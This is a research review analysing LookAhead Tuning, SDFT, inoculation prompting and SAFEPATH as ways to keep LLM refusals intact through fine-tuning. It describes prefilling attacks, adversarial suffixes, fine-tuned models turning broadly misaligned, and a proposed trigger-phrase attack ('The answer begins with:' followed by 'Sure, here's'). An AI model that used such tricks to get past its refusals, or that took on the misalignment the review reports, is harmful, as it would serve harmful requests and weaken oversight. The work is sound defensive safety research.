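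The model's weights won't necessarily change 20 times less, however, because Liu and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size. The preview instead reduces the share of each step that comes from the opening. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each of the other 99 a probability of 0.9. If one simply adds up the sizes of the gradients on the example tokens, the first token supplies 9% of the total without a preview (0.99 of 10.89) and 0.5% with one.

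The argument also depends on the aligned model following the connecting phrase. If it gave the previewed token a probability of 0.5, the gradient would still be half its maximum, and the first updates would teach the model to copy the preview. It would probably learn this quickly, since every training prompt contains the same phrase.

In a virtual preview, the model first copies "Let's solve this problem.", which takes about seven tokens, so the task-specific words start later and "In" moves from position 1 to about position 8. "In" may still be surprising there and produce a large gradient, but that gradient mainly affects what the model writes after "Let's solve this problem." The first word of a refusal depends on what the model writes directly after the user's request. Because the same weights produce both, the gradient can still affect refusals. "In" should also be less surprising in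 its new position, because an offer to help would be odd after "Let's solve this problem."

### The comparison with a constraint on early tokens

Liu and colleagues describe their method as an implicit form of the constrained loss, with a strong constraint on the previewed tokens and none on the rest. They write the loss in a form of their own, in which the strength *β<sub>t</sub>* runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0 should give ordinary fine-tuning, and a value of 1 should keep the model close to the aligned model. Leaving out the prompt and earlier tokens for brevity, the formula in the September 2025 version is

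$$L = -\sum_t \max(0, \ell_t), \qquad \ell_t = \log P_\theta(y_t) - \beta_t \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)$$

This loss can't be right. At *β<sub>t</sub>* = 0, *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so the maximum and the loss are always 0, however badly the model predicts the answer. At *β<sub>t</sub>* = 1, the loss rewards the model for making the example token more likely than it was in the aligned model and is unaffected if the token becomes less likely, which is the opposite of what a constraint should do.

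The formula would prevent training from starting. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* equals (1 − *β<sub>t</sub>*) log *P*<sub>aligned</sub>(*y<sub>t</sub>*). For any *β<sub>t</sub>* below 1, this is negative unless the model already gives the token probability 1. A negative value makes the loss and its gradient zero, so the weights never change.

Replacing the maximum with a minimum repairs the formula:

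$$L = -\sum_t \min(0, \ell_t) = \sum_t \max\bigl(0,\; \beta_t \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log P_\theta(y_t)\bigr)$$

At *β<sub>t</sub>* = 0, this is the cross-entropy loss. At *β<sub>t</sub>* = 1, it penalises the model only when the example token has become less likely than it was under the aligned model. Qi and colleagues derive the same limit for a very strong constraint, apart from a factor of 2. For values in between, the model stops learning from a token once its probability reaches *P*<sub>aligned</sub> raised to the power *β<sub>t</sub>*. If the aligned model gave the token a probability of 0.01, the model stops learning from it at a probability of 0.1 when *β<sub>t</sub>* = 0.5, and doesn't start learning from it when *β<sub>t</sub>* = 1.

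The version published in 2026 still has the error, but it probably did not affect the experiments. LookAhead Tuning uses the ordinary loss. The constrained-loss model that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison learned its tasks, which would have been very unlikely with the printed formula, so they presumably used the loss of Qi and colleagues.

Even with the formula corrected, a preview only loosely resembles a constraint. Throughout training, the constrained loss compares the current model with the aligned model it started from. If updates from later tokens make an example's first token less likely, the loss pushes its probability back up towards the old value. A preview makes no such comparison, so shifts in the opening's token probabilities caused by training on the rest of the answer can remain.

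At the start of training, though, a preview may protect the opening better. It keeps the gradient on the opening small from the first update, whereas the constrained loss needs a warmup to make the first updates smaller. Those updates cause most of the damage when the training data is harmless.

The biggest difference is that the constrained loss acts on ordinary prompts, the kind the model will receive in use, while a preview lowers the loss only on prompts that contain the preview.

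### Training with previews and use without them

Every fine-tuning prompt includes the phrase "The answer begins with:", but prompts in use almost never do. The model's refusals might therefore survive for either of two reasons. The previews may keep the updates to the answer's opening small, as Liu and colleagues argue. Or the model may come to associate what it learns with the connecting phrase, and behave more like the aligned model when the phrase is missing. In that case, the preview's content would hardly matter, and any fixed sentence at the end of the training prompts might work as well.

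Liu and colleagues found that, on harmful requests, the KL divergence from the aligned model over the first few tokens was lower after LookAhead Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't settle the question. The harmful requests in this test don't contain the connecting phrase, so a model whose new behavior depended on the phrase would also stay close to the aligned model on them.

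### What happens when a prompt template changes

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of mismatch in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with several prompt templates and tested each resulting model with different templates. Their test set, DirectHarm4, has 400 harmful requests, and they scored the responses the same way as for HEx-PHI.

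One recommended strategy, called Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, is to fine-tune a model without a safety prompt (a standing instruction to be helpful and safe) and then add one in use. With Llama 2's safety prompt in both training and use, the harmful-response rate was 18.1%. With the prompt in use only, the rate was 1.1%, but accuracy on the GSM8K math problems was 30.0% instead of 33.5%. The seemingly odd result that training with a safety prompt made the model less safe may have arisen because the model learned to solve arithmetic problems whenever it saw the prompt, which weakened the link between the prompt and refusing.

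LookAhead Tuning does the opposite, adding text in training and removing it in use. Lyu and colleagues also tested adding text only in training, using four different texts. The table shows the results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, Llama's harmful-response rate with the plain chat template was 2.8% and its accuracy 20.3%.

| Text added to the training prompts | Harmful-response rate, text kept in use | Harmful-response rate, text removed | Accuracy, text removed |
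|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Llama 2's safety prompt | 18.1% | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Reminders about safety before and after the request | 21.5% | 12.4% | 30.3% |
| An example of a harmful request and a safe response | 27.6% | 19.2% | 27.6% |
| The standard wording of Alpaca prompts | 46.4% | 8.1% | 15.6% |

For each of the four texts, the model was safer without it. The damage from fine-tuning evidently depends in part on the wording of the training prompts. The Alpaca wording, which has nothing to do with safety, is the most extreme case. The same model fulfilled 46.4% of the harmful requests with it and 8.1% without it.

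For LookAhead Tuning, the more relevant comparison is with a model trained without any added text, which had a harmful response rate of 11.0%. Compared with that model, adding and then removing Llama 2's safety prompt cut the rise in harmful responses by about half and slightly reduced accuracy. The Alpaca wording also lowered the rate, but the arithmetic skill did not transfer, and accuracy fell below that of the untuned model. The safety reminders had little effect on the rate, and the example of a safe response raised it.

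The safety prompt didn't help consistently either. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on OpenOrca, a large collection of general instructions, training with the safety prompt and then removing it gave a rate of 18.5%, compared with 36% for training without it. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, the rate was higher with the safety prompt (36%) than without it (23%). So changing the prompt can protect refusals, but not reliably. This makes it less likely that the mismatch alone explains LookAhead Tuning's effect, although none of these texts is much like a preview. Lyu and colleagues write that the mechanism behind their own strategy is not well understood.

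### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea as LookAhead Tuning, that a prompt can make the training data less surprising. Its goal is for a model to learn one trait from a dataset without learning another. The method adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait, and omits that instruction when the model is used.

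Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers in GSM8K in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model tended to answer unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, but still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish during training, so training puts little pressure on it to start speaking Spanish in general. A preview similarly supplies the first words of an answer in the training prompt.

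The content of the instruction mattered. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, so that it promotes anti-human views, for example. An instruction describing the model as malicious prevented most of this misalignment, as did one saying that its code often has subtle errors. A similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless trigger string, which suggests that changing the prompt isn't enough on its own.

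Wichers and colleagues compared many instructions in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. In their sycophancy experiment, only instructions that made the original model more sycophantic worked. But three that made it much more sycophantic still worked poorly, so making the data less surprising is not always enough.

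In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured this relationship. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 answers at a time, with training prompts that asked for shorter or longer responses. When the training answers were a quarter as long as the prompt would normally elicit, the fine-tuned model's answers became about half as long. The larger the gap between what the prompt elicits and what the data contain, the more the model changed. This suggests that training with a preview should change the model's openings very little, because the preview already makes the model likely to produce the exact opening in the training answer. The same experiments support the other explanation, because the changes were smaller for test prompts that differed more from the training prompts.

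The best evidence for that explanation comes from *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026). "Conditionalization" is their term for learning a behaviour only for prompts that contain a certain pattern. They repeated seven experiments on inoculation prompting and added irrelevant sentences to the training prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In five of the seven, at least some of these sentences suppressed some of what the model would otherwise have learned. They had the opposite effect in the Spanish experiment, and one experiment was inconclusive. When Riché and Warncke replaced a fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings, the suppressed behaviour often came back, as one would expect if the suppression had depended on the exact wording. They ran each condition only once. They think genuine inoculation accounts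 for most of the effect where the method works well.

Some of their results closely resemble what LookAhead Tuning aims for. For example, in the experiments on insecure code, irrelevant sentences weakened the broad misalignment more than the habit of writing insecure code. A comment below the post suggests that this happens because the model is trained directly on the coding habit, while the misalignment is a side effect, and a change of prompt may weaken side effects first. In LookAhead Tuning, the model is trained directly on the task, and the loss of refusals is the side effect. The fine-tuned model's good task scores without the connecting phrase therefore don't rule out conditionalization.

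*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives opposing evidence. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebos, and part of the protection remained when the prompt was also present in the test. If a model had only learned to be misaligned when it saw the prompt, it should have been misaligned in that test. These studies suggest that both mechanisms contribute, in proportions that vary between experiments.

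### When the training phrase comes back

If training ties a model's new behaviour to a phrase, that phrase can bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning that can lead a model to say it is Adolf Hitler. When the training data included an inoculation prompt, no model said this in tests without a system prompt, but 90% did when the test included the inoculation prompt. On other questions, these models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. Their rate rose to 13% under some other test prompts.

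A prompt can bring back a suppressed behaviour even if it doesn't resemble the prompts used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activations just before it responds. The behaviour returned more strongly when the activations on a test prompt were similar to those during training, and this similarity predicted the return better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5.

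LookAhead Tuning may introduce a weakness. It trains the model on thousands of examples in which the response starts with whatever follows "The answer begins with:" in the prompt. A user could add the same phrase to a harmful request, followed by a compliant opening such as "Sure, here's". If the model began its response with those words, the user would get the effect of a prefilled response without any access to the response. Liu and colleagues tested their models on plain harmful requests and on responses with the first tokens fixed in advance, but not on requests that specify how the response should begin. The risk is hypothetical, but it would be easy to test.

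### Experiments that could separate the two explanations

Two experiments would reveal the most about why LookAhead Tuning works. The first adds the connecting phrase to every training prompt without a preview after it. The second leaves the prompts unchanged and omits the first *m* tokens of each answer from the loss, as Zhang and Wu had suggested for fine-tuning in general. The table lists what each explanation predicts for these experiments and two others.

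| Experiment | If small updates to the opening protect refusals | If the changed prompt protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the connecting phrase but no preview | Little protection | About as much protection as with previews |
| Train on ordinary prompts and omit the first *m* tokens from the loss | About as much protection as with previews | Little protection |
| Train with previews and many rewordings of the phrase | Protection stays the same | Protection weakens |
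| Train with previews, then add the phrase to harmful requests in use | Most refusals remain | Refusals become less frequent |

The phrase-only experiment is flawed because "The answer begins with:" may lead the model to skip its usual offer of help and start with the answer, which would make the first token less surprising even without a preview. An irrelevant sentence of the same length, like those of Riché and Warncke, would be a cleaner comparison. Omitting tokens from the loss is a suitable comparison for the true preview. For the virtual preview, the equivalent would be to put "Let's solve this problem." before each answer, exclude that sentence from the loss, and leave the prompt unchanged.

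Liu and colleagues varied the length of the true preview and replaced the stock sentence of the virtual preview with a nonsense string. The nonsense string worked almost as well, but this fits both explanations, because a model can copy a nonsense string from the prompt and can also learn to associate the string with the new behaviour that follows it. Their paper doesn't include the phrase-only experiment or the one with omitted tokens, and nobody else appears to have published either for LookAhead Tuning.

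## What the LookAhead Tuning experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of preview only on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and, in separate runs, on the chat summaries of SAMSum. Each run went through the data three times, with 64 examples per update and a learning rate of 0.00002. Their training and testing code builds on Qi and colleagues' code, so the two groups' results should be easy to compare.

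Each model then answered the 330 harmful requests of HEx-PHI twice, with greedy decoding. The first time, it received only the request, and the second time, it also had to continue from three fixed tokens at the start of the response. A GPT model scored the responses on the same scale as before. This prefilling test is milder than the one in Qi and colleagues' paper, where the same aligned model fulfilled 42.1% of the requests after five tokens, compared with 9.7% after three tokens here.

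Liu and colleagues compared the previews with ordinary fine-tuning, the constrained loss, and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model first rewrites the training answers in its own words. Utility in the table is accuracy for GSM8K and ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference summary) for SAMSum. All figures are percentages.

| Method | GSM8K: safe, direct requests | GSM8K: safe, prefilling test | GSM8K: utility | SAMSum: safe, direct requests | SAMSum: safe, prefilling test | SAMSum: utility |
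|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, no fine-tuning | 99.39 | 90.30 | 26.69 | 99.39 | 90.30 | 25.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.67 | 46.97 | 42.91 | 69.09 | 30.61 | 52.74 |
| SDFT | 96.06 | 61.21 | 34.32 | 92.73 | 52.73 | 30.89 |
| Constrained loss | 98.79 | 50.30 | 35.56 | 69.70 | 36.06 | 50.06 |
| True preview | 98.48 | 60.61 | 38.21 | 94.85 | 49.39 | 51.08 |
| Virtual preview | 99.39 | 62.42 | 40.79 | 96.67 | 56.67 | 51.69 |

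LookAhead Tuning succeeded most clearly on direct requests after training on SAMSum. The model fulfilled 102 of the 330 requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 17 after tuning with a true preview, and 11 after tuning with a virtual preview. The previews lowered ROUGE-1 by one or two points.

The prefilling test revealed much more damage, even from fine-tuning on arithmetic data. Fine-tuning on GSM8K increased the number of harmful responses from 2 to 11 with direct requests, but from 32 to 175 when three tokens were prefilled. Training on arithmetic had evidently damaged the model's ability to recover from a bad start, which direct requests hardly revealed. With the virtual preview, the prefilling number after GSM8K was 124 instead of 175, still almost four times as many as before fine-tuning. After SAMSum, it was 143 instead of 229.

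Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "still slightly diminishes the original model's safety alignment". The word "slightly" is fair for direct requests but not for the prefilling test. The difference matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone who runs such a model can choose the first tokens of its response.

### What the averages mean

Liu and colleagues also average each measure over the two datasets. An average safe rate of 98% or 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how much safety there was to lose, so it helps to convert it into the share of the loss that a method recovers:

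$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{ordinary}}}{S_{\text{aligned}} - S_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Here *S* is the average safe rate. For the virtual preview on direct requests, the formula gives (98.03 − 82.88) / (99.39 − 82.88) = 15.15 / 16.51, or about 92%. The last column of the next table similarly gives the share of ordinary fine-tuning's utility gain that each method kept.

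| Method | Average safe rate, direct requests | Loss recovered | Average safe rate, prefilling test | Loss recovered | Average utility | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 99.39 | – | 90.30 | – | 25.88 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.88 | 0% | 38.79 | 0% | 47.83 | 100% |
| SDFT | 94.40 | 70% | 56.97 | 35% | 32.61 | 31% |
| Constrained loss | 84.25 | 8% | 43.18 | 9% | 42.81 | 77% |
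| True preview | 96.67 | 84% | 55.00 | 31% | 44.65 | 86% |
| Virtual preview | 98.03 | 92% | 59.55 | 40% | 46.24 | 93% |

The 92% comes almost entirely from SAMSum. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum added 100 harmful responses, but on GSM8K, the arithmetic dataset, it added only 9, which left little for any method to recover.

The utility average is stranger because it combines a percentage of correct answers with a measure of shared words. On the separate measures, the virtual preview kept 87% of the gain in arithmetic and 96% of the gain in summarising, while the true preview kept 71% and 94%. The virtual preview was designed to avoid this larger loss in arithmetic.

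### Self-distillation, the closest rival

SDFT is the only other method in the comparison that changes the training data. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* to reduce forgetting, the tendency of a model to get worse at other things while it learns a new task. They attribute forgetting to training answers that the model itself would have been unlikely to write, because learning them requires large changes to its weights.

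The remedy has three steps. First, the aligned model receives each training prompt with its original answer, labelled as a reference, and an instruction to write its own response using the reference as a guide. Second, a simple check catches bad rewrites. For arithmetic, the software extracts the final number from the new version and restores the original answer if the numbers differ. Third, the model trains on the rewritten dataset with the ordinary loss.

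SDFT makes the whole answer more probable, not just the opening, but it didn't protect refusals better than the two previews. On direct requests after SAMSum, the SDFT model gave 24 harmful responses, compared with 11 and 17 for the previews. After GSM8K it gave 13, no fewer than ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT should have done better if drift anywhere in the answer were equally dangerous, so these results modestly support concentrating on the opening, although SDFT's rewriting also changes the content and length of the answers.

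SDFT's utility score on SAMSum, measured by ROUGE-1, was only 30.89, compared with 25.07 for the untuned model. The reference summaries are terse and the aligned model is wordy, so a model trained on its own paraphrases probably keeps writing longer summaries in different words. ROUGE-1 gives such summaries lower scores even if they are no worse to read.

The arithmetic scores are harder to dismiss, and they conflict with the original SDFT paper. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, SDFT scored 34.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 31.9%. Liu and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from SDFT, 34.3%, but 42.9% from ordinary fine-tuning, so the results differ mainly in the ordinary baseline. Yang and colleagues used LoRA, and their ordinary run gained only 2.5 points over the untuned model. SDFT's advantage in arithmetic may disappear when ordinary fine-tuning works properly.

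The two papers also differ on how much fine-tuning on GSM8K reduces safety. Yang and colleagues report that the safe rate fell from 99.8% to 82.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 87.1% with SDFT. They used AdvBench, a different set of harmful requests, and matched keywords to decide whether a response was a refusal. After three passes over arithmetic problems, a model may answer a harmful request with something useless that contains no refusal phrase. Keyword matching would count that response as unsafe, while a judge that checks whether the request was fulfilled would not.

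SDFT did much better in their experiments on general instructions. After training on Dolly, the safe rate was 96.4% with SDFT and 81.7% without it. When the researchers appended adversarial suffixes (strings optimised to break refusals) to the requests, the rates fell to 72.7% and 26.5%. Liu and colleagues did not train on general instructions, where ordinary fine-tuning does much of its damage, so there is no comparison of SDFT and previews on the data SDFT handles best.

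Yang and colleagues also measured general helpfulness. They had a GPT-4 judge compare each model's answers to 805 varied instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The judge preferred the aligned Llama's answers 66.0% of the time. This fell to 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, but was 66.7% after SDFT. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore made the model much less helpful on other tasks. Liu and colleagues measured helpfulness only on the task being trained, so it is unknown whether a preview also prevents this loss. They also did not test whether their models refuse harmless requests more often, which would be an easy way to get a high safe rate.

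### Which differences could be chance

A safe rate measured on 330 requests has a margin of error. Near 60%, the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{330}} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5 points either way. On the prefilling test after GSM8K, SDFT scored 61.2%, the true preview 60.6% and the virtual preview 62.4%. In numbers of harmful responses, that is 128, 130 and 124. Liu and colleagues write that the virtual preview ranks first on all metrics, but here the three methods are tied. The constrained loss and ordinary fine-tuning are also too close to separate on this test (164 and 175).

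All the models answered the same requests, so comparing them request by request could detect smaller differences than these margins suggest. That comparison would require the individual scores, not just the totals.

Other differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance, including the drop from 102 harmful responses to 11 and the drop from 175 to 124 on the prefilling test after GSM8K. On direct requests after GSM8K, the virtual preview led to 2 harmful responses, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning. That difference is probably real, but the true preview's 5 could easily be chance.

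The losses in accuracy differ in the same way. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of a little under 3 points. The virtual preview's loss of 2.1 points could therefore be noise, but the true preview's loss of 4.7 points probably isn't.

These margins cover only the choice of test questions. Fine-tuning the same model twice, with the examples in a different order, also gives somewhat different results, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Qi and colleagues ran each of their main experiments three times. Across those runs, the harmful-response rate after ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between the two previews on direct requests.

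The measure also counts a response with a score of 4 as safe. *SDD* (2025), a paper on a defence against malicious fine-tuning, uses the same kind of measure and warns that a rate of zero does not mean there is no harmful content. When *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recalculated its results with 4 as the threshold, the harmful-response rate of its own method rose but stayed well below the rates of the methods it was compared with.

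The same might happen with LookAhead Tuning, with harmful-response rates higher throughout but in much the same order. I expect the prefilling results would change most, because a response that starts to comply and then hedges could well score a 4.

### Drift over the first eight tokens

To check whether previews work by protecting the opening of an answer, Liu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and the aligned model at 2, 4, 6 and 8 tokens, using HEx-PHI requests paired with harmful answers. The models trained with previews had drifted clearly less than the others over the first four tokens, but about as much from the fifth to the eighth.

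This pattern fits the safety results fairly well. At the first position the model has seen only the request, so low drift there should preserve refusals of direct requests. In the prefilling test, the fifth position comes after four tokens of a harmful answer. If fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour at that point as much with a preview as without one, the preview should give only partial protection in this test.

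Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that safety after fine-tuning is negatively correlated with drift in the first few tokens. Their evidence is thin. It comes from five fine-tuning methods and two datasets, which give at most ten models, all descended from the same Llama. The methods also differ in more than their effect on the first tokens, so a correlation between them can't isolate the role of that drift. SDFT fits the correlation poorly, since it drifted more than the previews over the first four tokens but tied with them on the prefilling test after GSM8K. The experiment by Qi and colleagues is still better evidence because it changed only the constraint on the first five tokens, though it applies mainly to harmful training data.

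### Longer previews and a nonsense prefix

A company would have to choose the number of previewed tokens, *m*. In Liu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, longer true previews made the model safer but often reduced its accuracy. The main experiments used six tokens. The best number could be different for another dataset, because six tokens are a small part of a worked solution but can be a quarter of a one-sentence summary.

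For the virtual preview, Liu and colleagues tried two alternatives to "Let's solve this problem." The sentence "Let's deal with this situation." worked about as well. The string "dadjalsasdfghkjzmnb" worked slightly worse, but the model still kept most of its safety and learned its task.

The nonsense string also protected the model's refusals, so the protection doesn't come from the preview's meaning. This rules out the explanations that "Let's solve this problem." works by making the model more careful or methodical, or by resembling the friendly openings the aligned model already tends to use.

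The result also casts some doubt on the copying explanation. Without a preview, the aligned model would give the start of "dadjalsasdfghkjzmnb" a probability of practically zero, far lower than that of any normal first word. If the model had not copied the string from the prompt almost from the first update, those tokens would have produced larger gradients on the opening than ordinary fine-tuning does, and refusals should have weakened more. Llama-2-7B-Chat may well copy it that early, and a little initial difficulty would explain the slightly worse results. If it doesn't, the protection must come from something else, such as the changed prompt. Measuring the loss on the string during the first ten updates would show how quickly the model starts copying it.

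The SAMSum scores suggest that a model trained with virtual previews mostly doesn't start its answers to users with the stock sentence. A typical reference summary has about 20 words. If the model also writes 20 words and scores 52.7%, the score after ordinary fine-tuning, about 10.5 words match. Four unmatched words at the start would lower the score to 2 × 10.5 / (24 + 20), or about 48%, but the model trained with virtual previews scored 51.7%.

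So unless the researchers removed the stock sentence before scoring, the model seems to have learned to write it only when the prompt announces it. This is conditional learning of the kind discussed in the previous section, but it affected only the stock sentence. The skill of summarising carried over to plain prompts almost intact.

Both previews add little computation or time to training. Training needed 2.18% more arithmetic operations with the true preview and 3.90% more with the virtual one, which also lengthens the answer. Liu and colleagues report that training time rose by 1.65% and 2.56%, respectively.

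### Why the constrained loss failed here

The most surprising result is that the constrained loss reduced the harmful-response rate on SAMSum only from 30.9% to 30.3%, or from 102 responses to 100. Qi and colleagues, who invented this loss, had reported a reduction from 23.4% to 3.2% with the same model and dataset.

| | Qi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, SAMSum | Llama-2-7B-Chat, SAMSum |
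| Passes, batch size, learning rate | 3, 64, 0.00002 | 3, 64, 0.00002 |
| Warmup | First 10 updates, for the constrained loss only | None mentioned |
| Decoding in the safety test | Sampling | Greedy |
| Runs | 3 | No repeats reported |
| Harmful-response rate, ordinary loss | 23.4% | 30.9% |
| Harmful-response rate, constrained loss | 3.2% | 30.3% |
| ROUGE-1, constrained loss | 50.1% | 50.1% |

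A missing warmup is the likely cause. Without one, Qi and colleagues' constrained loss had almost no effect on SAMSum either (23.1%), because it doesn't restrain the first and most damaging updates. The drift measurements are consistent with this explanation. The constrained loss is designed to hold the opening in place, but it left more drift over the first four tokens than a preview did, which would happen if the opening had moved before the constraint took effect.

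The difference in decoding can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Sampling gives a model more chances to depart from a refusal than greedy decoding does, so it should have raised Qi and colleagues' rates, not lowered them.

Still, this is an inference. In the instructions published with their code, Liu and colleagues name a script for ordinary fine-tuning, which they reuse for the previews, but none for the constrained loss. The warmup is also easy to overlook because it isn't part of the formula. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses the constrained loss as a baseline, following the official implementation, and describes its settings only by the three constraint strengths.

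If the explanation is right, the comparison is unfair to the constrained loss. The evidence for previews also has a bigger gap. On SAMSum, the virtual preview reduced the harmful-response rate to 3.3%, hardly lower than the 3.8% that Qi and colleagues reached with a warmup alone. A warmup requires only a one-line change to the training settings and no change to the data.

Kim and colleagues blame poor training settings for much of the damage. They also keep a running average of the model's weights during fine-tuning, which holds the weights closer to their original values, and they report better results than methods that need additional safety data.

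Liu and colleagues mention no warmup for any of their models, so ordinary fine-tuning probably did damage to their baseline that a better schedule would have avoided. Previews might still help even with a warmup, especially on the prefilling test, for which Qi and colleagues give no results with a warmup alone. One could test this by fine-tuning Llama on SAMSum with a warmup, once with previews and once without, and running both safety tests.

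### Independent tests and use

All the evidence on LookAhead Tuning comes from experiments that its inventors, Liu and colleagues, ran on Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. They state that they have not tried other model families or models that process images. Nobody else appears to have published a test of the method, and there is no public sign that any company offering fine-tuning as a service uses it.

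The published script can rewrite a dataset for any model whose tokenizer is available, so there is no technical obstacle to testing newer models. A fine-tuning service could also apply it to customers' data automatically. Newer models are the more interesting test because Cao and colleagues found that many of them lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning. They may copy a preview more reliably than Llama 2, which would help. But their makers may have trained them to refuse in more varied ways, in which case the first few tokens would have less effect on whether they refuse.

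*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) introduces a similarly named method, LookAhead Defense, which previews the next change to the model's weights rather than the next words of an answer. Before each update, it takes a trial step and checks whether the model has become less likely to give its original responses to a stored set of harmful requests. If so, it adds a penalty to the loss. Unlike LookAhead Tuning, it needs safety examples during fine-tuning, and its results don't show whether answer previews work.

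## SAFEPATH: training a reasoning model on an eight-token opening

Keeping a model's opening as it is, as LookAhead Tuning tries to do, doesn't help if the model is poorly aligned. The company DeepSeek has released small reasoning models made by distillation, that is, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text written by its much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. These models are good at mathematics, but they also answer many harmful requests. Each writes its reasoning between two markers before giving its answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning usually starts with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model ends up refusing.

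In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two of the distilled models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The phrase is eight tokens long, and the models get no training on what should follow it. The paper came out in May 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later that year.

### Training on eight tokens

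A SAFEPATH training example consists of a harmful request, the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and the phrase. It leaves out the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model learns how to start thinking but not when to stop. If *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>8</sub> are the tokens of the phrase, the loss for a harmful request *x* is

$$L_{\text{safety}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{8} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

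This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on a very short answer. All of the loss comes from the opening, which would contribute only a small part of it in a dataset of complete refusals.

After training, the model writes the phrase and then continues with whatever text it assigns high probability. No training example shows it how to reason about safety, so the method works only if the model can already recognize a harmful request once its reasoning turns to safety. Qi and colleagues' experiment with base models and the words "I cannot" also relied on what the models had already learned.

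The training set can also contain ordinary mathematics problems with complete solutions, which are there to protect the model's reasoning. If *α* is the share of harmful requests in the data, the average loss per example is

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{maths}}$$

where *L*<sub>maths</sub> is the cross-entropy loss over a whole solution.

Two months before SAFEPATH, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, improved models' mathematical reasoning by training mostly on the openings of solutions, some only eight tokens long. They first had two models write 1,000 solutions to each of 500 problems, and found that solutions to the same problem tend to begin alike. Then they cut off correct and incorrect solutions at various points and had the model finish each one 32 times. Qwen-Math-7B-Instruct reached the right answer 85.7% of the time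 when it started from the first four tokens of a correct solution, and 86.1% of the time when it started from those of an incorrect one.

Mistakes evidently come after the opening, so an opening can be used as training data even if nobody has checked the answer. In Ji and colleagues' method, unsupervised prefix fine-tuning, the model writes only the opening of one solution per problem and trains on it. It also trains on a small share of complete solutions, which keeps it from forgetting how to finish. The method performed as well as a standard one that generates 16 solutions per problem and keeps a correct one, but it took 75% less time to train and 99% less time to generate solutions.

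The openings in that work came from the model itself, so training on them reinforced something it already did. SAFEPATH instead supplies the phrase "Let's think about safety first", which a reasoning model would hardly ever start with by itself. The earlier work shows that a few tokens can change how a model reasons, but it gives little evidence about the side effects of an unfamiliar phrase.

### Results on two distilled models

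The two models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, called the 7B and 8B models below. The harmful requests came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and adversarial prompts. Jeung and colleagues trained the 7B model on 400 harmful requests and no mathematics, in 100 updates of four examples each, which took 4.1 minutes. They trained the 8B model on 40 harmful requests and 40 mathematics problems, in 20 updates, which took 1.5 minutes.

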